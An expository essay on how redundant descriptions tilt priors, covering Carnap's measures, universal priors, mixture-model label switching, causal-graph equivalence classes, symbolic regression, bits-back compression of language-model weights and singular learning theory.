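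The coin labels are only partly redundant, so ignoring redundant labels does not fully explain why the structure measure succeeds. If the coins are numbered arbitrarily, it makes no difference which one is called number 1. But if the numbers follow the order of the tosses, HHHT and THHH are different observations, unlike two edge settings in the same orbit on the cube. The five classes are orbits of a gauge-like redundancy only for someone who learns just the total number of heads. Both measures give equal weight to rows within a class. They differ in whether a class gets more weight for having more members, and this determines whether the learner learns anything from the tosses.

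Carnap thinks there are compelling reasons for one step in the structure measure, giving equal weight to the state descriptions within a class, because logic should treat all individuals alike. He is much less sure about the other step, giving equal weight to the classes. Earlier theorists would have justified it by the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no reason to prefer one possibility. Carnap considers that argument invalid here because structure descriptions differ conspicuously in their logical features. In his view, only the consequences of the measure can justify this step.

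By 1952 he treated it as one choice among many. Sterkenburg gives the formula for the whole family in the case of two outcomes. After h heads in t tosses, the probability of heads is

$$\frac{h + \lambda/2}{t + \lambda}.$$

The learner gives its initial probability of 1/2 the weight of λ tosses. The structure measure has λ = 2, and the state measure is the limit as λ goes to infinity. With λ = 10, three heads in a row raise the probability of another to 8/13, or about 0.62. With λ = 0, the learner adopts the observed frequency, so it is certain of heads after a single head. The treatments of class size in this family therefore range from learning too fast to not learning at all, and none is uniquely correct.

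### The price of weighing classes equally

The main objection to the structure measure is that its predictions depend on how many properties the language can express. Carnap's general rule shows this. Suppose the language distinguishes k kinds of individual and w of those kinds have the property in question. If s<sub>1</sub> of the s individuals examined have the property, the next one has it with probability

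$$\frac{s_1 + w}{s + k}.$$

With heads as the only property, k = 2 and w = 1, so the probability of another head after three heads is 4/5. Adding a word for "shiny" to the language gives four kinds of coin, two of which show heads, and the probability drops to 5/7, even though nobody has checked whether any coin is shiny. With ten properties there are 1,024 kinds, 512 of which show heads, and the probability is 515/1,027, or about 0.501. As the vocabulary grows, the structure measure behaves more like the state measure.

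Carnap saw the dependence on w and k as an advantage. A highly specific property should start with a lower probability than a vague one, and Laplace's rule leads to contradictions when applied to every property regardless of how specific it is. But Solomonoff, who had studied with Carnap in Chicago, objected to the effect of a richer language. Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff later recalled that predictions depended less on the data as the language became more complete, and that Carnap admitted the difficulty.

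Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, illustrates a related problem with ravens. An observer who records only "black" or "not black", and regards all proportions of black ravens as equally likely, starts with a probability of 1/2 that a raven is black. Another observer, who records "black", "white" or "coloured" and regards all mixtures of the three as equally likely, starts with 1/3. After three black ravens, the first observer expects the next to be black with probability 4/5, and the second with probability 2/3. Splitting "not black" into two categories changes the prediction about black ravens. Rathmanner and Hutter describe this as a failure of regrouping invariance, the requirement that merging or splitting categories should make no difference.

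No choice of λ solves the problem. In the standard family of priors for such data, each category has a parameter that works like a number of imaginary observations, and merging two categories adds their parameters. Equal parameters stay equal after every merger only if they are all zero. This means setting λ = 0, and then one black raven makes the observer certain that the next will be black.

Equal weights for classes also make general laws hard to believe. Among N coins, "all heads" is one of N + 1 classes, and after s heads in a row its probability is (s + 1)/(N + 1). After 100 heads from a population of a million coins, this is about one in ten thousand. In an infinite population it is always zero. Carnap accepts the result and argues that it is harmless, because an engineer who calls a law reliable is betting on one bridge, or on the bridges of the next thousand years, not on every instance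 in the universe. Hutter replies that scientists come to believe strongly that all ravens are black after seeing only a tiny fraction of them. He says the hypothesis "all black" needs a positive prior probability of its own to account for this.

Treating all orderings alike also prevents a prior from learning a pattern in the order of the tosses, even when that order is observable. After the tosses HTHTHTHT, for example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/10 because it uses only the totals. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that such a system cannot detect that position in a sequence matters. Carnap replied that he had not designed his methods for ordered domains.

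### Rules that choose representatives

A tilt can also arise when all the orbits are the same size, if a learner fixes the gauge badly. Imafuku (2025), in *Syntactic Structure, Quantum Weights*, gives a toy model of this in an appendix. It has two variables, a and b, each of which is +1 or −1. The redundancy consists of changing both signs at once, so the only invariant quantity is the product W = ab. There are four descriptions in two orbits of two:

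| | W = +1 | W = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the orbit (a, b) | (+1, +1), (−1, −1) | (+1, −1), (−1, +1) |
| Kept by rule A | (+1, +1) | (+1, −1) |
| Kept by rule B | (+1, +1) | (+1, −1), (−1, +1) |

Programs in the model have to print particular values of a and b, so the language needs a rule about which values it allows. Rule A requires a = +1 and keeps one description from each orbit. Rule B keeps one description for W = +1 and two for W = −1. If ℓ(W) is the length of the shortest description and g(W) the number of descriptions kept, then the weight of an orbit is

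$$P(W) \propto g(W)\, e^{-\Lambda \ell(W)},$$

where Λ is a positive constant. With Λ = ln 2 this is the same accounting as before, with g in place of N. If the descriptions all have the same length, rule A gives each orbit a probability of 1/2, while rule B gives 1/3 to W = +1 and 2/3 to W = −1. Rule B has produced a tilt of one bit between two orbits that are alike in size and description length.

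Rule B isn't a gauge fixing in the strict sense, which requires exactly one description from each orbit. Its wording is also odd, because Imafuku states it as choosing a description with a = b where possible, and (−1, −1) satisfies that condition too. If the rule allowed (−1, −1), both orbits would have two descriptions and the tilt would disappear.

Imafuku compares g(W) to the Faddeev–Popov determinant, which physicists include in gauge theory calculations to compensate for the way a gauge-fixing rule samples different orbits. With this factor, the result doesn't depend on the rule. The equivalent correction in the toy model is to divide each description's weight by g(W), which restores equal probabilities. The tilt from rule B is therefore better understood as a weighting error that a learner can correct than as evidence for W = −1.

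The toy model doesn't depend on Imafuku's main thesis, which is the far more speculative claim that the exponential weights of quantum theory come from counting redundant programs. The counting is straightforward. A shorter core program leaves more room for padding within any fixed length limit, so the number of padded versions falls exponentially as the core gets longer. To connect this with physics, Imafuku has to assume that the paths objects follow in classical mechanics are exactly the stationary points of description length. Imafuku then recovers the value of Planck's constant by assuming that a description of the universe fills the information capacity of its horizon and using a formula that already contains Planck's constant. Imafuku presents this as a consistency check, not a derivation.

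### How far a universal machine limits the tilt

Equal weights prevented learning when the descriptions were rows of coins, but they allow it when the descriptions are programs. Hutter considers all strings of some large fixed length, treats each as an equally likely program, and asks what fraction of them print the data. Shorter programs have more padded versions, and counting these gives each program the same weight as the universal prior does. "Print heads forever" is a short program, so it has far more padded versions than the long program that prints a particular jumbled row of 100 tosses. A learner who counts programs therefore expects more heads after a run of heads.

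A universal machine also limits how far conventions can favour one hypothesis over another. Let r be the length of the shortest program that prints the observations. By the coding theorem, the net gain of any hypothesis that prints a finite record of observations lies between zero and a constant, however many equivalent descriptions it has.

Hutter proves a related result for priors over complete descriptions, including the conventional parts. Let f be a short program that takes a complete description x and computes its invariant content y. On the cube, x would be the twelve edge bits and y the six face parities. Then

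$$\sum_{x\,:\,f(x)=y} 2^{-K(x)} = 2^{-K(y)}$$

up to a constant factor. Adding up the weights of all the complete descriptions in an orbit gives roughly the weight of the reduced description. Two observations establish this:

- The sum is not much smaller than 2<sup>−K(y)</sup>. A program can start with y and search for an x that f turns into y, so at least one member of the orbit is only slightly more complex than y.
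- The sum is not much larger either. The sums for all y add up to at most 1, and a computer can approximate each of them from below. Up to a constant factor, 2<sup>−K(y)</sup> is at least as large as any set of weights with these two properties.

The result holds for orbits of any size, because in a universal language the extra length b adjusts to the size of the orbit. Among rows of 1,000 coins, the class with 500 heads has about 2<sup>995</sup> members, and describing most of them takes about 995 bits more than describing the class. The class with 1,000 heads has one member, which takes no extra bits. In both cases log<sub>2</sub> N and b nearly match. The four-coin example had a tilt because its format uses the same number of bits for every row.

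That format also lets the tilt grow without limit. The state measure lowers the weight of the all-heads class, relative to equal weights for classes, by 1.7 bits for four coins and about 94 bits for Carnap's 101 coins. Under the universal prior, this reduction stays below a constant however many coins there are. Hutter's theorem also shows that the universal prior satisfies regrouping invariance up to a constant factor, since merging "white" and "coloured" into "not black" is a simple computation.

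The constant in this theorem depends on the program f as well as on the universal machine, so the guarantee is weaker for a redundancy that takes a complicated program to recognise. Hutter ignores constants "of reasonable size", such as 100. The tilts in the four-coin example and in Imafuku's model are less than three bits, far too small for the theorem to rule out.

The universal prior also does not settle what to expect after three heads. Hutter concedes that its predictions can be arbitrary when the data are shorter than a typical compiler. He proposes placing all existing scientific knowledge before the new observations and having the learner predict how the whole record continues, which makes the prediction less sensitive to the choice among reasonable machines.

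## What do statistics and data compression show about redundant models?

Statisticians and engineers usually write their models in a fixed format, such as a list of parameters, a graph or a formula, rather than in a universal language. In a fixed format, the tilt need not stay below a constant. Some of them have measured the tilt, and some have found ways to remove it.

### Groups with interchangeable labels

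A mixture model treats data as coming from several overlapping groups, each with its own share of the data, average and spread. A common test case is a list of the speeds of 82 galaxies. A three-group model of this list needs three shares, three averages and three spreads. The data don't determine which group comes first, so the same model can be written in 3! = 6 equivalent ways, and a model with k groups can be written in k! ways.

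Bayesian statisticians choose the number of groups by comparing marginal likelihoods. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over all settings of its parameters, weighted by their prior probabilities. The prior divides its weight among the k! labellings, and the average adds up their contributions. These two effects cancel, so the redundant labellings don't change the marginal likelihood, just as the conventions cancel in the cube example.

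The exact average is usually too hard to compute. In 1995 the statistician Siddhartha Chib proposed a shortcut that rearranges Bayes' theorem. For any one setting θ*,

$$m_k(x) = \frac{f_k(x \mid \theta^*)\,\pi_k(\theta^*)}{\pi_k(\theta^* \mid x)},$$

where f is the probability of the data under that setting and π(θ*) is its prior density. Both are easy to calculate. The denominator is the density of θ* after seeing the data, which Chib estimated from a random walk that visits settings in proportion to their probability.

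Radford Neal showed in 1999 that the shortcut can fail for mixtures, and Marin and Robert (2008) explain why in *Approximating the marginal likelihood in mixture models*. The true density has k! matching peaks, one for each labelling of the k groups, and each peak holds 1/k! of the probability. The walk often stays at the peak where it started. The estimate then puts all the probability on that peak, which makes the density k! times too high and the marginal likelihood k! times too low. The error is a factor of 6 (2.6 bits) for k = 3 and 720 (9.5 bits) for k = 6, so a comparison between the two models would be wrong by a factor of 120 in favour of three groups.

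Marin and Robert test this on the galaxy data. The first two rows below give the natural logarithms of their estimates. The last row is the first row minus ln k!, which is what the shortcut would give if the walk never left one peak.

| Number of groups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labellings | −115.68 | −103.35 | −102.66 | −101.93 |
| The shortcut as run | −116.37 | −105.14 | −104.19 | −103.91 |
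| The shortcut at a single peak | −116.37 | −105.14 | −105.84 | −106.72 |

With all labellings included, five groups beat three by a factor of about four, and the figures fall again from six groups on. If the walk had stayed at one peak, three groups would have beaten five by a factor of nearly five. In the actual runs, the error was too small to change the choice. The error is exactly ln k! for two and three groups, but less than half of that for four and five, because the peaks overlap and the walk moves between them.

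Because of this overlap, adding ln k! doesn't correct the estimate. Marin and Robert instead use a correction that Berkhof and colleagues published in 2003. They average the density over every relabelling of θ*, which restores the missing peaks no matter where the walk went. For more than five groups, they save time by using a random sample of 100 relabellings.

Chib had tried gauge fixing, by imposing a constraint on the parameters that only one labelling should satisfy. Marin and Robert object that such constraints slow the walk down and often fail to isolate a single peak. For instance, if two groups have nearly the same average but different spreads, a rule that sorts groups by their averages chooses exactly one member from every orbit but cuts through the middle of a peak.

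### Causal graphs

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and no path along the arrows leads back to its start. Suppose fire causes smoke and smoke sets off an alarm. The graph fire → smoke → alarm implies that once we know whether there is smoke, the alarm gives no further information about fire. The graphs fire ← smoke ← alarm and fire ← smoke → alarm imply the same thing, so no amount of passive observation can distinguish the three. By contrast, fire → smoke ← alarm implies that fire and alarm are independent until we learn about the smoke.

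Two graphs imply the same independences if they connect the same pairs of variables and agree on every place where two unconnected variables both point at a third. Such graphs form a Markov equivalence class. The class is an orbit only for someone who cannot intervene, because an intervention can distinguish between its members. For example, filling a room with smoke from a machine would show whether smoke causes fires.

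Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, used a computer to count the classes for up to ten variables. With ten variables there are about 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> classes, which contain 3.73 graphs on average. Of these classes, 27.5% contain only one graph, while the class in which every pair of variables is connected contains 10! = 3,628,800. A prior that gives every graph the same weight therefore favours this class, which asserts no independences, over any single-graph class by 21.8 bits.

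Some popular methods introduce another bias. A walk over graphs that changes one arrow at a time tends to get stuck, so Friedman and Koller (2003), in *Being Bayesian About Network Structure*, used a walk over orderings of the variables instead. A graph fits an ordering if every arrow points from an earlier variable to a later one. Once the ordering is fixed, each variable's causes can be chosen independently, so a short product gives the total weight of an enormous number of graphs. On 500 cases simulated from a network of 37 variables, the walk over orderings settled within 10,000 steps, while walks over graphs that started from different places were still in different regions after 500,000.

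The drawback of this faster approach is that it counts each graph once for every ordering it fits. The graph fire → smoke → alarm fits one ordering, and fire ← smoke → alarm fits two, so the second has twice the prior probability of the first. More data of the same kind never changes this ratio, because the two graphs are equivalent and give the data the same probability. Friedman and Koller also compare a chain of n variables, which fits one ordering, with a graph in which one variable points to all the others, which fits (n − 1)!. For ten variables, the difference in log prior probability is 18.5 bits.

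With three variables, we can work out all the priors by hand. There are 25 graphs in 11 classes. The prior in the last column gives every ordering the same weight and divides that weight equally among the eight graphs that fit the ordering.

| Type of class (number of classes) | Graphs per class | Equal weight per class | Equal weight per graph | Equal weight per ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows (1) | 1 | 1/11 | 1/25 | 1/8 |
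| One arrow (3) | 2 | 1/11 | 2/25 | 1/8 |
| Two arrows, not meeting head to head (3) | 3 | 1/11 | 3/25 | 1/12 |
| Two arrows meeting head to head (3) | 1 | 1/11 | 1/25 | 1/24 |
| Three arrows (1) | 6 | 1/11 | 6/25 | 1/8 |

If every graph gets equal weight, the six graphs with three arrows are together six times as probable as the one graph with none. If every ordering gets equal weight, the two probabilities are equal, because the graph without arrows fits all six orderings and each graph with three arrows fits only one. The advantage of having more graphs and the advantage of fitting more orderings cancel here, but not always. With equal weight per ordering, a graph whose only two arrows meet head to head is a third as probable as the graph without arrows.

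Friedman and Koller call the discrepancy "unfortunate" but caution against overstating it, because equal weight per graph is itself far from equal weight per class, and people use it mainly for convenience. They also mention an argument in favor of the discrepancy, that a graph which fits more orderings assumes less about what comes before what and so deserves more prior probability.

Several papers try to remove the extra weight given to graphs with many orderings. Ellis and Wong (2008), in *Learning Causal Bayesian Network Structures From Experimental Data*, added a correction to the sampling method. According to Kuipers and Moffa (2015), in *Partition MCMC for Inference on Acyclic Digraphs*, such corrections help with small graphs but work poorly on larger ones, because the average number of orderings per graph grows exponentially with the number of variables. The formula they quote gives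 about 30 for ten variables and well over a thousand for twenty. The average number of graphs per class stays near four, so they consider that overcounting much easier to correct. Niinimäki and Koivisto (2013), in *Annealed Importance Sampling for Structure Learning in Bayesian Networks*, give a fast algorithm for counting the relevant orderings, so the excess weight can be divided out.

Kuipers and Moffa's solution is a form of gauge fixing. They put all variables with no incoming arrows in one layer, delete them from the graph, put the variables that now have no incoming arrows in the next layer, and continue until none are left. Fire → smoke → alarm has three layers, while fire ← smoke → alarm has two, with fire and alarm together in the second. Each graph has exactly one such arrangement, so a walk over arrangements counts it once. The walk is slower than one over orderings but has no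 bias among graphs, though it still counts a class once for each graph in it.

Evidence is mixed on whether the ordering tilt matters in practice. On a standard Boston housing data set with 14 variables and 506 observations, Kuipers and Moffa found that the walk over orderings was best at finding the highest-scoring graphs. It also seemed to spend too much time among graphs that scored 10 to 14 points lower, which they suspect is due to the bias. But *Bayesian structure learning and sampling of Bayesian networks* (2021) cites simulations in which averages over the biased samples came very close to the true graphs. This is plausible with plenty of data, because the evidence for one class over another grows with the number of observations while the prior's tilt stays the same.

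### Formulas with many spellings

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Programs usually represent a formula as a tree, with operations such as + at the branching points and variables or adjustable parameters at the tips. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) generated every tree of up to ten nodes from a small set of operations. About 5.2 million trees were valid, but they represented only 134,234 distinct formulas, an average of about 39 trees per formula.

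The duplicates arise in several ways:

- swapping the two sides of a sum or product, as in x + θ and θ + x;
- factorising or expanding the same polynomial;
- exchanging the names of two parameters;
- writing a parameter differently, as in e<sup>θ</sup>x and θ<sup>2</sup>x, which both fit any positive slope;
- using two parameters where one would do, as in θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub> + x.

Some formulas can be written in more ways than others of the same length. A straight line, θ<sub>1</sub>x + θ<sub>2</sub>, and a power law, θ<sub>1</sub>x<sup>θ<sub>2</sub></sup>, both take five nodes as expression trees. Swapping the sides of the sum and of the product gives four ways to write the line. The power law has only two, because swapping a base with its exponent changes the formula. Counting these reorderings alone, a prior with equal weight for every tree makes the line twice as probable as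 the power law, a difference of one bit. A program that generates trees at random also tries the line twice as often.

Bartlett and colleagues fit one representative of each formula to the data and transfer the fitted parameters to its other spellings. They then rank all the spellings by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to state the formula, its parameters and the remaining errors. Equivalent spellings fit equally well, but one may be shorter or need less precise parameters. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) describes the same procedure, in which the search for the lowest description length covers every variant. Each formula therefore gets the score of its best spelling, and its other spellings don't improve that score. This is the analogue of K-complexity for formulas. Adding up the weights of all the spellings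 would instead favor a formula with 39 equally short ones by 5.3 bits.

An alternative is to avoid generating duplicates. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) restricts the grammar so that only formulas with different meanings remain. This also reduces the range of formulas covered, and the paper describes the result as a complete search of an incomplete space.

Whether we add up a formula's spellings or keep only the best one could affect scientific conclusions when rival formulas score nearly the same. Bartlett and colleagues applied their method to measurements of how fast the universe has expanded at different times. About 40 formulas described the data more economically than the Friedmann equation of standard cosmology. A few bits more or less for each formula could reorder such a list, though nobody has shown that the Friedmann equation would move up.

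### Getting the bits back

Bits-back coding, a data compression method that goes back to 1993 work by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp, can recover the bits used to specify a convention without removing the convention from the format. A sender who can choose among several equivalent codes uses the choice to encode part of another message.

For example, suppose Alice wants to send Bob the state of a cube, in a format that requires all twelve edge bits, along with a long file.

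1. Alice takes the next seven bits of the file, say 1011001.
2. She flips corners until the seven connecting edges from the gauge-fixing rule hold these bits. Exactly one of the 128 settings in the orbit does so.
3. She sends the twelve edge bits.
4. Bob computes the face parities, which tell him the state. He then reads 1011001 off the seven edges and adds it to his copy of the file.

Alice has sent twelve bits, but seven of them were bits of the file that she had to send anyway. The state itself cost her five, which is what a reduced description would have cost. He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024) state the general rule in *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*. If the C members of an equivalence class all have probability P under the code, then encoding the class takes

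$$-\log_2 (C \times P) = -\log_2 P - \log_2 C$$

bits, so a sender who encodes one particular member wastes log<sub>2</sub> C. The left-hand side has the same form as total-weight complexity. Bits-back coding turns that sum over descriptions into a number of bits that somebody can save on a disk.

This works only if Alice has other data to send, since with only one cube she would still have to transmit all twelve bits. Bob also needs a rule for identifying which member of the orbit she chose.

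He and colleagues apply the method to the weights of language models, the numbers that a model learns in training. They start with models that another method, SliceGPT, has already made smaller. Rotating the list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next, then reversing the rotation at the next layer's input, leaves the output of these models unchanged. The encoder first rotates the weights to a standard orientation. It then removes some bits from the part of the file already written, converts them into a rotation, and writes the weights with that rotation applied. The decoder compares these weights with the standard orientation to recover the rotation, then restores the bits that were removed. The first of these bits come from the model's large input layer.

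The expected saving is about 10% within the repeated blocks that make up most of such a model. The measured saving on whole models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights was lower, at 3 to 5% of the original size, because the input and output layers take up space but have no rotations to exploit. For one version of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, SliceGPT alone reduced the size by 9.4%, and adding bits-back coding brought the reduction to 14.1%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose slightly from 6.86 to 6.98.

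The small loss occurs because the weights are stored as 16-bit numbers and must be rounded after rotation, so the symmetry is not exact. He and colleagues add a short list of corrections for the weights with the largest errors, which removes nearly all of the loss if the list includes enough weights.

SliceGPT also introduced much of the redundancy. An ordinary language model of this type doesn't have these rotations, because its shortcuts carry numbers past each layer unrotated. SliceGPT allows them by adding two tables of weights to the shortcuts in every block. By He and colleagues' formulas, the bits their method recovers equal half the space those tables occupy.

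Language models also have a permutation symmetry like that of mixture models, since reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the model's outputs if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. He et al. mention this symmetry but measure savings only for rotations. A layer of 10,000 units has 10,000! equivalent orderings, and permutations could save at most the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is about 118,000 bits, or 12 bits per unit. If each unit has 8,000 weights of 16 bits, the layer takes 1.28 billion bits, so the saving is less than one part in ten thousand.

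### From fixed formats to universal languages

Chib's shortcut miscalculated the marginal likelihood of the mixture models. The prior and the model together define that quantity, so everyone agreed on what the shortcut should have computed. The causal graphs raise a different problem, because there is no such agreement on which prior to use. Giving equal weight to classes, graphs or orderings produces three different priors, and calculating correctly with one of them doesn't show that it was the right choice. Carnap faced the same problem with his two measures. A statistician can correct a bias towards some models if it comes from faulty sampling, but has to argue for or against one that comes from the prior.

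The tilts in these fixed formats also grow with the size of the model. Counting only one labelling of a mixture adds 2.6 bits for three groups and 525 bits for a hundred. In a universal language this addition would stop growing, as it does for the large cubic grid, because a short program can sort the groups by their averages and break ties by a rule. A program could use Kuipers and Moffa's layers in a similar way for orderings of causal graphs.

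A universal prior could still have biases as large as the ones that matter here. The differences between three and six groups, between a chain and a star of ten variables, and between the smallest and largest classes of graphs are all under 22 bits, well within the constants that Hutter is willing to ignore. We therefore can't tell from the measurements whether a universal prior favours, for example, graphs that fit many orderings.

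## How do redundant parameters affect what a neural network learns?

A neural network is another fixed format. Its architecture determines how many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, it has and how they combine to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Networks often have far more weights than examples, so a vast number of settings fit equally well. Many of these settings compute the same function, meaning they give the same output for every input. Others give different outputs for inputs that the examples don't cover. If some functions have many more settings than others, training may be more likely to find those functions.

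### Many settings for one function

A typical network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* discusses three common ways to change the weights without changing the function:

- Permutation: swap two units in a layer, along with all their weights, like swapping two labels in a mixture model.
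- Rescaling: double the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out. Any other positive factor works too.
- Rotation: rotate the numbers that pass between two layers and then reverse the rotation, as He and colleagues did to save space. This works only where there is no cut-off at zero in between.

We can count permutations, but rescalings and rotations form a continuum, so we measure volume instead. If we draw all the weights at random, as programmers do before training, the probability that the network computes a function f is f's share of the volume. This probability acts as a prior P(f) over functions. Like the universal prior, it adds up all the descriptions of f, but the descriptions are weight settings rather than programs. A Bayesian learner then eliminates the settings that contradict the examples, as it does with programs.

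### The free energy

When outputs are continuous, the parameter settings that compute one exact function usually have zero volume. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, therefore measures the volume of settings that approximately compute the function, and how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. In a regular model, different settings always make different predictions. Neural networks are singular, meaning they violate this and related conditions.

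The theory's main quantity is the free energy F<sub>n</sub>, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood after n examples. A model with lower free energy explains the data better. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$F_n = nL_n + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$

L<sub>n</sub> is the loss of the best setting, measured as the average surprise per example. λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. The last term is a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

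In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1. This is because n examples determine each parameter to within about 1/√n. The surviving share of the prior volume therefore shrinks by a factor of √n for each parameter, which adds ½ log n to the free energy. In a singular model, some directions in parameter space barely affect the predictions, so the volume shrinks more slowly. If ε is the amount of extra loss we tolerate, the volume within that tolerance behaves like

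$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

for small ε, and setting ε to 1/n gives the terms in the free energy.

The free energy is a tradeoff between fit and volume. Suppose function A has a loss 0.01 lower than function B, but its λ is higher by 5. With 1,000 examples, A's better fit lowers its free energy by 10 relative to B's, but its smaller volume raises it by about 35, so the Bayesian learner favours B. Beyond about 4,200 examples, the learner favours A.

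### A line with one parameter too many

In the simplest example, the models y = wx and y = abx can express the same straight lines through the origin, but the second splits the slope into two factors. Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the line unchanged.

Let x and the noise in y both have variance 1, and let every parameter have a uniform prior between −1 and 1. An error of δ in the slope raises the loss by δ²/2, so n examples are too few to detect an error much smaller than 1/√n. In the one-parameter model, the share of settings whose slope lies within δ of the true slope is δ.

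In the two-parameter model, suppose the true slope is 0.5. For a given a, b has to lie within δ/|a| of 0.5/a. Since b can't exceed 1, the size of a has to be between 0.5 and 1. Adding up the permitted widths gives a share of

$$\delta\int_{0.5}^{1}\frac{da}{a} = \delta \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,\delta.$$

If the true slope is 0, a can have any size. The permitted width for b is again δ/|a| on either side, until it covers the whole range, and the share is

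$$\delta + \delta\int_{\delta}^{1}\frac{da}{a} = \delta\left(1 + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Since δ is proportional to the square root of the extra loss, λ is 1/2 in all three cases. When the slope is 0, the logarithm in the last formula makes the multiplicity m equal to 2. The general rule in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives the same λ. The rule is to rewrite the loss near a point as a product of powers of the coordinates. If the rewriting doesn't distort volumes, λ is one divided by the largest power. Near a = b = 0, the extra loss is already such a product, a²b²/2, so λ is 1/2, and m is 2 because both coordinates have the largest power.

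| Examples | Slope tolerance | y = wx, any slope | y = abx, slope 0.5 | y = abx, slope 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.69% | 5.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.069% | 0.79% |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.000069% | 0.0015% |

If the penalty were based on half the parameter count, which is 1 for the second model, that model would be penalised by a factor of 1,000 relative to the first with a million examples. At slope 0.5, the actual penalty is a factor of 1.4, regardless of the number of examples. At slope 0, the second model does better than the first, and its lead grows with the number of examples because of the log log n term.

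### Shared and special redundancy

The parameters a and b can be rescaled at every slope, so rescaling has little effect on comparisons between slopes. It does favor smaller slopes by a fixed amount, because the limits on a and b cut the curves off at different lengths. A slope of 0.1 has 3.3 times the volume of a slope of 0.5, and more data doesn't change this ratio. Slope 0 has additional freedom, because when either a or b is 0, the other can have any value. The volume at slope 0 is 8 times that at slope 0.5 in the first row of the table, 11 times in the second and 21 times in the third.

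Orbit size would be a misleading guide to weight here. Every rescaling leaves the setting a = b = 0 unchanged, so its orbit has only one member, and the four coins lost weight when their orbit was this small. But many nearby settings are nearly as good, because a and b can both be wrong by 0.1 while their product is wrong by only 0.01.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, makes a similar distinction in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). If networks had only the obvious scaling symmetry, he would consider it a "boring technical thing". The theory interests him because different regions of parameter space have different degeneracies, directions in which the weights can change with little or no effect.

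When a network has more units than a function needs, many different settings of its weights compute that function. For example, if the weights coming out of a spare unit are all 0, the weights going into it can be anything. A function that needs every unit doesn't leave any weights free in this way.

*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) considers a model with 3 inputs and 5 outputs whose predictions depend on the product of two weight matrices. With three hidden units, it has 9 + 15 = 24 weights. If the true product has rank 3, the highest possible, its 15 entries are all free and λ is 7.5, whereas half the parameter count is 12. If the true product is zero, setting the 9 first-layer weights to 0 reproduces it whatever the other 15 are, so λ is at most 4.5. The correct penalty therefore depends on the rank that statisticians want to find, and the paper proposes a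 way around this circularity.

### Description length and programs

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) turn these volumes into code lengths in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. A sender names a probability distribution from an agreed list, then sends the data encoded with that distribution. The name is shorter if more of the parameter volume lies close to the distribution. They prove that some code of this kind exceeds the length of an ideal code built from the true distribution by only λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded amount.

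With a million examples, stating the slope in y = wx to the necessary precision takes 10.0 bits. In y = abx, stating the slope takes 10.5 bits if it is 0.5 and 7.0 bits if it is 0. Stating a and b separately to the same precision would take 20 bits. When the slope is 0.5, about half of those bits would be wasted on choosing between pairs of a and b that give the same slope.

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. Kurumadani (2024) notes in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* that exact values are known for particular models, but there is still no broadly applicable method. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced a version of λ for the neighbourhood of one trained network. To estimate it, researchers sample weights at random near their trained values, favouring those with low loss, and measure how much the loss rises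 on average. A small rise indicates many harmless directions and a low λ.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link with compression on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. This number rose linearly with the estimated λ across a large range of training checkpoints, with an R² of 0.98. (The theory predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but over a limited range the two are hard to tell apart.)

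The fits leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training, so a correlation between them is weaker evidence than it would be across unrelated networks. The estimates of λ are also sensitive to the settings of the random walk, and Urdshals and colleagues expect them to differ from the true values.

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) apply the same geometry to computer programs. They fix the number of symbols and states in the Turing machines they encode, so every program is equally long. They let a universal machine misread each entry of the code with some probability. Because these probabilities vary continuously, the discrete programs sit in a continuous parameter space with a loss defined at every point.

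The influence g<sub>i</sub>(x) of entry i of the code on input x is the number of ways in which misreading that entry alone can make the output wrong. To second order, the averages of g<sub>i</sub>(x)g<sub>j</sub>(x) over all inputs determine the curvature of the loss around the program. If every entry influences the output independently, the program has no flat directions at this order. An entry that the machine never reads has an influence of 0, so it can take any value without changing the output. Such unused entries increase the program's volume, much as padding increases the number of copies of a short program.

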